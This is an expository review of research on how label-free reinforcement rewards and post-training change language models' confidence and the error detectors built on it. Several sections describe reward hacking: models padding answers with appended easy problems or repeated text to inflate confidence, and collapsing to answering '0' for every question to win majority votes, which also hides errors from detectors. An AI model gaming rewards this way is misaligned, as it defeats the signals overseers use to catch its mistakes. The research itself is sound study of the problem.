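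Rewarding the model only for self-certainty improved its mathematics about three quarters as much as training with labels did, and improved its programming more than labels did. The 1.5B model's score on MATH500 rose from 9 to 53 percent, but a good part of that gain probably came from learning to respond properly to a chat-style prompt, since the model had often produced repetitive nonsense before training.

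Zhao and colleagues also used a Mann–Whitney U test to check how well self-certainty ranked the models' right answers to MATH500 above their wrong ones. Dividing the test's U statistic by the number of right–wrong pairs gives AUROC. Average self-certainty rose both with Intuitor and with training on correct answers, and self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones best in the Intuitor model.

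Average confidence rose, so a threshold set before training would flag fewer answers. Some of that drop would be justified, because the error rate on MATH500 also fell, from 46 to 39 percent. An operator could correct the rest by refitting the threshold, because the ranking of answers by confidence is good.

However, the run lasted only 58 updates, a single pass through the problems. After ten updates, the 3B model scored 61.8 percent on the MATH benchmark and 81.1 percent on GSM8K, slightly above its final scores. The remaining 48 updates kept rewarding confidence without improving the model's mathematics. The ranking held through those updates, but it might not hold through several hundred more.

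### When a frozen copy keeps the score

In those runs, the model being trained also computed its own self-certainty, so the scorer changed with every update. Zhao and colleagues also tried using a frozen copy of the original base model to read each solution and compute the reward. Around the hundredth update, the model being trained learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses suddenly got much longer and its accuracy collapsed, while its confidence scores from the frozen model kept rising.

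Appending an easy problem and its solution raises self-certainty because the score is an average over tokens. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the frozen model's self-certainty averages 10 over the 200 tokens of a wrong solution, and 16 over the 300 tokens of an easy problem with its solution. The whole response then averages 13.6, so it looks more confident even though the mistake is unchanged. Perplexity and average token entropy have the same weakness. Part of the fall in accuracy may also have come from the grading program reading the answer to the appended problem.

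The ordinary version, in which the scorer updates along with the model, stayed stable under the same settings. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an updating scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but their experiments with a larger model make that doubtful as a general rule. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training with the original recipe and an updating scorer made this tendency worse. They got a stable run only after simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more solutions per problem.

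How the reward enters the update also matters. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so if the model becomes equally more confident in all seven solutions, none of them gains an advantage. To gain one, the model has to write different text. Zhao and colleagues removed this restraint in another experiment by maximizing self-certainty directly, the way ordinary training minimizes a loss. The model could then increase its score simply by inflating its logits. Accuracy rose for a while and then collapsed.

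### Five rewards and how each one fails

He et al. ran longer experiments with five rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on the AIME and AMC mathematics contests. With majority voting as the reward, accuracy at first kept up with training on correct answers, but later fell while the reward kept rising.

The other rewards produced a similar rise and fall. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, and nearly every setting eventually failed. When they combined the settings that had worked best, the model still collapsed at around step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the data.

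These choices did greatly affect how soon training collapsed. With majority voting, the smallest mini-batches led to collapse within 20 steps. Sampling 32 answers per problem led to collapse within 180 steps, while a run with eight answers lasted a full pass. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. That isn't surprising, because at the theoretical optimum a $\beta$ this small lets one point of reward multiply an output's odds by $e^{200}$. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7B model.

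The five rewards are close relatives of common detector scores, and they failed in different ways.

| Reward | What it measures | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average divergence from a uniform distribution | Gradual decline |
| Majority voting | Whether the final answer matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
| Sequence probability | Product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
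| Average log-probability | Mean log-probability of the written tokens | Repetition |
| Negative token entropy | Mean entropy with the sign reversed | Repetition |

Sequence probability falls with every extra token. An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a sequence probability of 0.36. A careful solution of 200 tokens at 0.99 each gets only 0.13, even though every token in it is more probable. The easiest way for a model to increase this reward is therefore to leave out its explanation. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded sequence log-probability, answers quickly became shorter and accuracy dropped as well.

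Averaging removes the penalty on length but rewards the model for adding predictable text. A wrong solution of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.30 has a perplexity of 1.35. If the model adds 300 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each, the average becomes −0.08 and perplexity falls to 1.09. Repeated text is very easy to predict, so it also lowers average token entropy. Zhao and colleagues report an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on negative entropy, wrote the same character over and over after only a few updates, whatever the prompt.

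The majority-voting reward has no term for individual tokens, so padding or trimming a response can raise the reward only by changing the final answer. This helps explain the slower decline.

Self-certainty is harder to explain. He and colleagues suggest that pushing the model's output distribution away from uniform at each position is a milder pressure than maximizing probability directly. That may be right, but self-certainty is still an average over tokens, and in the frozen-scorer experiment a model was able to raise it by padding.

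The decline isn't always gradual. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models with self-certainty as the reward, and performance collapsed in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra training in mathematics, failed after about 200 steps. By then it had trained on about 100,000 sampled answers, twice as many as the smaller models had in the main Intuitor runs. The two studies needn't contradict each other, because the encouraging result on ranking may come from a point in training before performance collapses.

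Of these long experiments, He and colleagues' came closest to measuring ranking. For each problem, they checked whether the most confident of the eight answers was right, and for most of the confidence rewards they also tracked the correlation between reward and correctness. The most confident answer was right less often as the models collapsed. But this measure compares only answers to the same problem, whereas AUROC also compares answers to different problems. If all eight answers are wrong, the most confident one is wrong too, however low its confidence is compared with answers to other problems. So a drop in this measure can come from lower accuracy alone, with no change in AUROC.

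### One problem at a time

He and colleagues picked 25 random problems from MATH500 and trained the model on each one separately to see what training does to a single question. They used average log-probability as the reward and ran 100 updates, with eight sampled answers per update. After each update, they checked whether the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely token, was right.

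In 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model just became more confident in it. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. With so few problems, the true share that changes could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. As the sharpening theorem predicts, the outcome depended mostly on whether the most confident of the eight samples tended to be right.

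The problems the model still got wrong after training are the worrying ones for a detector, because the model's hesitation used to mark them as likely errors and training removed it. Each is also a purer case than any real training run, because the model was trained on that problem alone.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the effect spreads to other problems. They chose six problems on which the most confident sample was mostly wrong, trained the model on each separately, and tracked its greedy answers to two other problems. Both answers went from wrong to right, even though the training reinforced a mistake.

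So sharpening on one question does carry over to others, which the formulas left open. But this result doesn't show how often it helps, because the two test problems were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model's most confident answers to them were already mostly correct, and a little sharpening was enough to make it give those answers. If it had leaned towards a wrong answer on a test problem, sharpening might just have made it more confident in that answer.

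### Agreement as the reward

Training with majority voting rewards the same agreement among sampled answers that semantic entropy measures. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with 32 sampled solutions per problem.

On MATH and a collection of old AIME problems, this worked about as well as training on correct answers. On the harder DAPO problems, it initially reached about three quarters of the final performance of label-based training, but accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Agreement and the KL divergence from the original model jumped at the same time. Training on MATH collapsed in a similar way when it ran for more than two passes through the data.

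After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with "1", surrounded by a few incoherent words. So the trivial solution described in the previous section occurs in practice.

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, using majority voting to set the reward. At step 846, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams for a problem about a sucrose solution and $\tau_0/k$ for one about a moment of inertia, but gave "0" as its final answer to both. All the sampled solutions agreed on "0", so they earned the full reward. The model could apparently still solve the problems, but its final answers no longer depended on its reasoning.

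Semantic entropy would miss both failures. If an operator groups the sampled answers by their final result, they all fall into one group, so every question scores zero. When all scores are identical, the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. (AUROC is defined only if some answers are right, and some may be, because the correct answer to a few questions is 0.)

A detector that averages entropy over individual tokens would instead flag every answer, because the text around the "1" is, according to Shafayat and colleagues, essentially random, with very high entropy. It couldn't pick out the rare right answer, but the operator would know that something had gone badly wrong. The physics answers are harder to catch this way because most of their tokens belong to sensible reasoning, so the average over the whole response could look normal. But comparing the last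 line of the reasoning with the final answer would reveal the problem.

People will soon notice if a model answers "0" to everything. The period just before is more dangerous, when agreement is rising and accuracy has only started to fall. Shafayat and colleagues show that a developer can detect this fall with a modest number of labels. They held out 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 170, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step. They chose the stopping point by accuracy, though, and a detector might work best at an earlier step.

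### Runs that don't collapse

Whether the model collapsed in these experiments depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues repeated the majority-vote training on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. Across three random seeds, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did.

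Their explanation is that the model overfits to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. Shafayat and colleagues add that training on a small set settles down because a problem provides no further training signal once all its sampled answers agree. On a large dataset, new problems keep producing disagreements, and giving every problem the same answer becomes the easiest way to remove them.

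But training can preserve a model's accuracy and still ruin a detector. Shafayat et al. also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without labels on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy held up, but by the end, for nearly every problem, the model gave the same answer each time they sampled it. In a separate study, He et al. report 68 percent accuracy for the same model after majority-vote training on the same problems. If its answers were as uniform in that run, the model repeated a wrong answer every time on about ten of the 30 problems. Before training, some of those errors would have shown up as disagreement between samples, but these studies judge runs by accuracy, so both count as successes.

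He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems where the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. They then trained the model to agree with itself on those problems. The most surprising result is that accuracy on AIME and AMC still improved, even though none of the majority answers was correct after about 100 steps.

A wrong vote can still give some useful feedback. Suppose four of eight samples give the wrong answer 12, three give other wrong answers, and one gives the right answer, 15. The vote mistakenly rewards the four 12s and gives nothing to the 15, but it correctly gives nothing to the three other wrong answers. Three of the eight rewards therefore match what grading against the answer key would give. The winning solutions may also have useful features, such as working in steps and stating the result in the expected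 format, that can help on other problems. He and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes the early gains from this kind of training largely to learning the output format.

On the 32 training problems, though, this is a clear case of evasion. Before training, the model's sampled answers disagreed, so a detector that compares samples could have flagged the errors. Training made the samples agree more while the majority answers stayed wrong, so the detector would flag fewer answers without any fall in errors. The gains on AIME and AMC don't show whether the model also became more confident in its remaining errors there.

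Training on easy problems also delays collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, judging ease either by the model's accuracy or by how strongly its answers agreed, and saw no collapse in three passes through the data. The majority answer is usually right on easy problems, so there are fewer mistakes to reinforce. Agreement among the model's answers quickly reached about 90 percent, which again leaves little to learn from.

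In another experiment they collected the original model's majority answers once and used them as fixed labels. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was about the same as when the votes changed during training. Fixed labels avoided the severe failure that a frozen scorer caused in Intuitor. A frozen scorer gives a mark to any text, so the model can learn to write text that scores well for bad reasons. A fixed label rewards only one particular answer, so padding doesn't help, and neither does answering "0" to everything. The drawback is that wrong labels are never corrected, and the model learns to repeat them with confidence.

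Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, make the vote harder to exploit. In one version, the model answers each question and a rephrased copy of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. In a second version, the votes come from a teacher model that slowly follows the one in training. A third combines the two. They report that training stays stable where it often collapses with simpler rewards, but the gains in accuracy are uneven. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, the rephrasing version scored 93.7 percent on GSM8K against 89.8 for plain majority voting, and 81.2 against 79.8 on MATH500. It was slightly behind on AIME 2024, at 15.1 against 15.8.

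Both ideas make the trivial solution harder to reach, which may be enough in practice, but neither removes it. A model that answers "0" to both a question and its rephrased copy still earns the full reward, and a teacher that follows the student will eventually learn to vote for "0" as well.

The rephrasing version can also make errors harder to detect. Rephrasing a question is one way to find errors, since a model that is guessing may change its answer when the wording changes. Co-rewarding trains the model to give the same answer to both wordings. If the majority answer is wrong for both, each wording's majority answer reinforces the mistake on the other, and an operator who later tries rephrasing will see a consistent answer. Zhang and colleagues compare the methods by accuracy, which doesn't distinguish consistent mistakes from hesitant ones.

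## What ordinary post-training does to the signal

Most developers never reward a model for being confident. They pretrain it to predict the next token in a large collection of text, then post-train it, which means training it further to follow instructions, give answers people like and solve problems with checkable solutions. Post-training can still change how well the model's confidence tracks correctness, as a side effect.

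### Why pretrained models start out fairly well calibrated

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training texts, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why this favours calibration. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability. A share $p(A)$ of the training text falls in this set, and so does a share $\hat p(A)$ of the model's own output. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all probabilities sum to one again. The loss changes by

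$$-p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\bigr)$$

and the slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. If the model puts too much probability on $A$, the slope is positive, and a slightly smaller $s$ reduces the loss. Training that can make this adjustment will keep making it until the two shares agree.

This argument compares the model's output with its training text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the meaning of answers. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70 percent of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right on only 60 percent of them. Lowering that answer's probability would reduce the loss, so pretraining should close the gap. But the model can learn this only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give.

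To test the idea, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, nearly all the base models (pretrained only) were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters.

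Even without post-training, base models lost this calibration when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. They were underconfident on the school problems of GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but many of the samples disagreed with it. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a model usually can't predict what answer a long chain of reasoning will reach.

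### What preference training changes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that an RLHF model looked very badly calibrated. Dividing every logit by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on several tasks, which suggests that RLHF had mostly changed the scale of the confidence values. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment can't undo.

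A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a similar loss on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The pretrained model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched how often each was right, and post-training weakened that match considerably. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that RLHF generally worsened Llama-70B's log-probabilities, as measured by both ECE and an area-under-the-curve score. The worse area-under-the-curve score was an early hint that RLHF might harm how the probabilities rank answers as well as their scale.

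Newer models still lose calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, testing the tuned versions with both a plain prompt and the chat format that users normally see. The accuracy column compares the base model with the tuned model in chat format.

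| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

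All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. On average, tuning added 0.13 to the expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format added another 0.03. The smaller model in each family ended up worse calibrated than the larger one.

The chat format matters partly because of who appears to be giving the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher, on average, when the answer was in the model's turn. An operator who uses this probability as a detector score would therefore see fewer alarms when the same answer is placed there.

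The type of post-training matters more. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on examples minimizes cross-entropy, as pretraining does, but DPO doesn't.

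Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite two more specific explanations from earlier work. Reward models tend to give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct, and optimizing for preferences can concentrate probability on one answer and away from others that may be right. The first comes close to rewarding confidence directly, although the developers didn't intend it.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the decline to developers optimizing for accuracy without measuring calibration. The same criticism applies even more to ranking, which most of these before-and-after comparisons omit. An operator with labelled answers may be able to correct even an ECE as bad as 0.42. In the earlier trivia tests, instruction-tuned models still ranked their answers fairly well, so ordinary tuning leaves much of the signal intact.

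### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training also affects whether a model answers at all. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

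Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, make the same criticism of the binary rewards in RLVR. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a hard question: one right, six wrong and one "I don't know". The right answer scores +2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38, so the update discourages the honest abstention as much as it does each false answer.

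Guessing isn't necessarily bad for a detector. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It should have abstained, but a detector that compares samples would flag those answers. Guessing can even raise AUROC by adding low-confidence errors that are easy to rank below right answers. But later training may sharpen the model's distribution until it gives the same wrong date every time, which a detector that compares samples would miss.

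Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each test question and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80 percent sure does better by abstaining. This removes the incentive to guess, but only if developers adopt it in the benchmarks they care about most.

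### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

When an outcome depends partly on chance, as it may in a biological experiment, the best a model can do in advance is state a probability. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to do this. A model that states probability $q$ earns $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. This should encourage honesty, because the average reward is highest when $q$ is the true probability.

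GRPO spoils this by dividing each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and the two sampled forecasts are 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecast earns 0.25 more than the other. If it doesn't, that forecast earns 1.10 less. On average it therefore does worse:

$$0.7 \times 0.25 - 0.3 \times 1.10 = -0.15$$

But subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1. The bolder forecast now scores +1 in 70 percent of cases and −1 in 30 percent, an average of +0.4. The division has removed the extra penalty for being confidently wrong, so the update pushes the model towards the forecast of 0.9. Larger groups have a weaker form of the same bias, which grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

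In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO pushed each forecast to 1 percent if the true probability was below one half and to 99 percent if it was above. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 with GRPO. It was at most 0.04 with two other common algorithms and with a version of GRPO that, like them, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards. Reward on held-out experiments started falling early in the GRPO run, so a developer who tracked it would have had some warning.

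Standard GRPO also made the forecasts worse at ranking events by likelihood. AUROC, here the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't, was 0.69 with standard GRPO and 0.72 with the alternatives. In the simulation, it was 0.75 with standard GRPO and 0.82 with the alternatives, because standard GRPO gave an event with a true probability of 55 percent the same forecast as one with 95 percent. An operator can adjust a forecast of "99 percent" to a lower number, but can't use the forecasts to tell apart events that got the same one.

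The result shows that a small detail of the algorithm, GRPO's division, can create overconfidence even when the reward discourages it. It doesn't show that the division harms a logit-based detector, because these forecasts were numbers written in the answer, which such a detector doesn't read.

### Accuracy rises while ranking gets worse

Results on RLVR and calibration are mixed. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO improved accuracy more than fine-tuning on examples did, but left the models overconfident, while fine-tuning gave much better calibration. In Ma and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, GRPO lowered ECE on four of five mathematics benchmarks. Higher accuracy alone can improve an overconfident model's calibration, and on MATH accuracy rose from 21 to 36 percent as ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.35.

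*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied ranking instead. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B were trained on 20,000 mathematics problems, using a version of GRPO with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. The bias that Bereket and Leskovec identified therefore can't explain these results.

Their confidence score was perplexity, with lower values meaning more confidence. For each test problem, they sampled 16 answers and computed the AUROC, which is how often a right answer had lower perplexity than a wrong one. They averaged the AUROC over the problems. As GRPO training went on, accuracy rose and the average AUROC steadily fell. The same happened with GSPO, a related algorithm that updates whole sequences instead of single tokens.

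For the 7B model trained with GRPO, AUROC on the AIME 2025 contest was 0.54, barely better than guessing. At that value, a wrong answer has lower perplexity than a right one slightly less than half the time, so the ranking had nearly disappeared. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as wrong answers having lower perplexity than right ones, but that would mean the ranking had reversed, with an AUROC below 0.5.

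### The linear stand-in for AUROC

Their explanation starts from the GRPO update. Let $\ell_i$ be the average log-probability per token of answer $i$, which is the negative logarithm of its perplexity. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\bar R$ be the average reward of the $G$ answers in the group. To first order, the update increases the sum on the left below, with the rewards held fixed. Simple algebra turns this into a sum over pairs:

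$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\,\ell_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i<j}(R_i - R_j)(\ell_i - \ell_j)$$

A pair of two right answers or two wrong answers contributes zero because both have the same reward. A pair with one right and one wrong answer contributes the right answer's log-probability minus the wrong one's. GRPO therefore trains the model to increase the sum of these gaps.

AUROC uses the same pairs but counts only whether each gap is positive, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10. GRPO in effect uses the size of each gap instead, which makes it a linear stand-in for AUROC.

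The two can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, a model gives two right and two wrong answers to one question.

| | $\ell$ of right answers | $\ell$ of wrong answers | Average gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.20, −0.50 | −0.40, −0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| After | −0.05, −0.45 | −0.40, −0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Before the update, three of the four right–wrong pairs are in the correct order. Afterwards, the stronger right answer is further ahead of the wrong answers, but the weaker one ranks below both. The average gap has still grown, because the stronger answer's lead outweighs the small gaps in the two pairs that are now in the wrong order. The model's confidence has not fallen for any answer. This matches what Wang and colleagues think happens in practice, where GRPO overfits to easy samples and perplexity falls for right and wrong answers alike.

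Their formal proof uses scaling. If every $\ell$ becomes ten times as large, the average gap also grows tenfold, but the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. The linear objective can therefore improve without limit while AUROC doesn't change. Statisticians call such a stand-in inconsistent because optimizing it doesn't guarantee the best AUROC. The proof applies to any algorithm that scores answers by reward alone, because the resulting objective is linear in the log-probabilities.

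The theorem shows only that GRPO guarantees nothing about ranking. It doesn't prove that ranking has to get worse, and on some questions a larger average gap will come with a better ranking. It also describes one update on a fixed group of answers, whereas a real run draws new answers as the model changes. The evidence that ranking gets worse comes from the training runs.

### Making the update depend on confidence

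Wang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), replaces the linear stand-in with a logistic one. If $t$ is the right answer's $\ell$ minus the wrong answer's, the loss for the pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly the curve flattens. The strength of the push on each pair is then proportional to $1/(1+e^{t/\tau})$. A pair in the wrong order gets a strong push, while a pair with a large positive gap gets almost none. This stand-in is consistent, so minimizing it fully would also give the best AUROC.

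With $\tau = 0.5$, the largest gap in the "after" row of the table, 0.39, gets a weight of 0.31, while the reversed pair, with a gap of −0.05, gets 0.52. Plain GRPO gives both pairs the same weight and keeps pushing the large gap wider, no matter how wide it already is.

CAPO also skips some answers based on their perplexity under the base model. It skips right answers with high perplexity, which Wang and colleagues treat as probable lucky guesses, and wrong answers with very low perplexity, whose reasoning they assume was nearly correct. Without this filter, the model's entropy gradually rose and accuracy stalled or fell. Adding the filter to GRPO, without the logistic loss, didn't improve AUROC.

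The table compares the two methods. The AUROC figures are for AIME 2025. The last two columns give accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 when a program samples 16 solutions, adds up the confidence of those that reach the same answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

| Model | AUROC, GRPO | AUROC, CAPO | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, CAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 20.3 | 25.3 |
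| 7B | 0.54 | 0.79 | 33.3 | 38.3 |

Without this selection step, CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. Selection added five percentage points on two contests of 30 problems each, which is only three problems in total. The AUROC gains are more convincing, because CAPO improved on GRPO in all six mathematics benchmarks with both models. Whether the method works outside mathematics is still unknown.

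Unlike the experiments that rewarded confidence alone, CAPO needs labelled answers. It raises the model's confidence in right answers relative to wrong ones, so the model can't do well by becoming equally confident in everything.

### Same question or different questions

Zhao and colleagues came to almost the opposite conclusion about GRPO. In their experiments with self-certainty as a reward, they also examined a model trained with ordinary GRPO, which was rewarded for correct answers, and concluded that this training had improved its ability to assess itself. The two groups disagree partly because they compared different sets of answers. Zhao and colleagues pooled one answer to each MATH500 problem, so they compared right answers with wrong answers to other problems, while Wang and colleagues compared only answers to the same problem.

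*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives the formula that connects these measures. If $N_{\text{same}}$ and $N_{\text{diff}}$ are the numbers of right–wrong pairs from the same question and from different questions, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

where each $A$ is the share of those pairs in the right order. Pairs from different questions dominate. With 100 questions, ten answers to each and half of them right, there are 250,000 right–wrong pairs, of which only 2,500 come from the same question. If ranking within questions fell from 0.70 to pure guessing, pooled AUROC would drop by just 0.002.

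For a score based on gaps between logits, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports 0.583 for pairs from the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled figure, 0.799, almost completely hides the weak ranking within questions. Pairs from different questions gave the higher figure in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score.

Confidence measures that don't come directly from output probabilities show a similar pattern. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested a probe on about 1,000 questions that had both right and wrong answers among ten sampled answers. The probe's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was 0.65, lower than its overall AUROC on every dataset. Counting how often each answer appeared worked about as well.

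The main reason is that hard questions tend to produce both low confidence and wrong answers, so a score that reflects only difficulty can do well across questions. Such a score is the same for every answer to a given question, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates differences between tasks from differences within a task, for models that carry out tasks in several steps. Replacing each confidence value with its task's average leaves only the differences between tasks, and comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty.

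Which measure matters depends on how the signal is used. An operator who flags doubtful answers for human review usually has one answer to each of many questions, and so needs good ranking across questions. Choosing the best of several answers to one question requires good ranking within that question, because its difficulty is the same for every answer. Training with confidence as the reward in GRPO also requires good ranking within a question, because GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same question.

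Ranking answers to the same question still matters somewhat for flagging. If thousands of people ask the same question and the model samples its answers, some people will get the right answer and others a wrong one. A score that reflects only the question's difficulty will flag all of these answers or none.

GRPO could therefore improve ranking across questions while damaging it within them, so both groups could be right. But the evidence for the improvement is weak, because Zhao and colleagues inferred it from higher average self-certainty, which can rise without any change in ranking. The two groups also used different scores and models, and Zhao and colleagues trained for 58 updates, while Wang and colleagues trained for 400 to 600.

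*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO narrowed the gap in average probability between right and wrong responses in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Sharpening alone can narrow this gap without changing how responses rank across questions, as in the earlier two-question example.

Wang and colleagues test this more directly by letting the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. They use the same threshold for every question, as a working detector would. When both models answered the same share of questions, the one trained with CAPO was right more often than the one trained with GRPO, even though their overall accuracy was similar. This suggests that the GRPO model's confidence could also be better at separating right answers from wrong ones across questions, but it doesn't show whether GRPO made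 that separation worse than it was before training.

Part of the decline within questions may come from a change in which problems the average covers between the start and end of training. AUROC can be computed only for problems with at least one right and one wrong answer among the 16 samples. As accuracy rises, the easiest problems drop out because every sample is right, and some harder ones enter when the model solves them for the first time. This affects the comparison between CAPO and GRPO less, because the two models solve about the same share of problems.

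## Training methods that aim to keep confidence informative

Plain RLVR gives a confident mistake the same reward as a hesitant one. CAPO instead makes each update depend on how confidently the model ranked its right and wrong answers. Other methods reward a model for giving honest probabilities, train it to vary its wrong answers, or teach it to abstain.

Many of these methods train stated confidence, a number such as "0.7" that the model writes after its answer. A logit-based detector instead reads the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which can differ greatly from the stated number. For example, a model can give the token "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 and then write that it is 40 percent sure. Good results for stated confidence therefore don't show that the token probabilities are still informative.

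### Rewards that favour an honest probability

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. The rule is proper if, on average, no other number scores better than the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the expected reward is

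$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q=p$. The model therefore does best when the confidence it outputs equals its true chance of being right.

If the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 scores −0.24 on average, stating 0.8 scores −0.28, and stating 1 scores −0.40. A reward for confidence alone reverses this order, giving 0.6, 0.8 and 1. That reward would still be highest for a stated confidence of 1 if the answer had only a 10 percent chance of being right.

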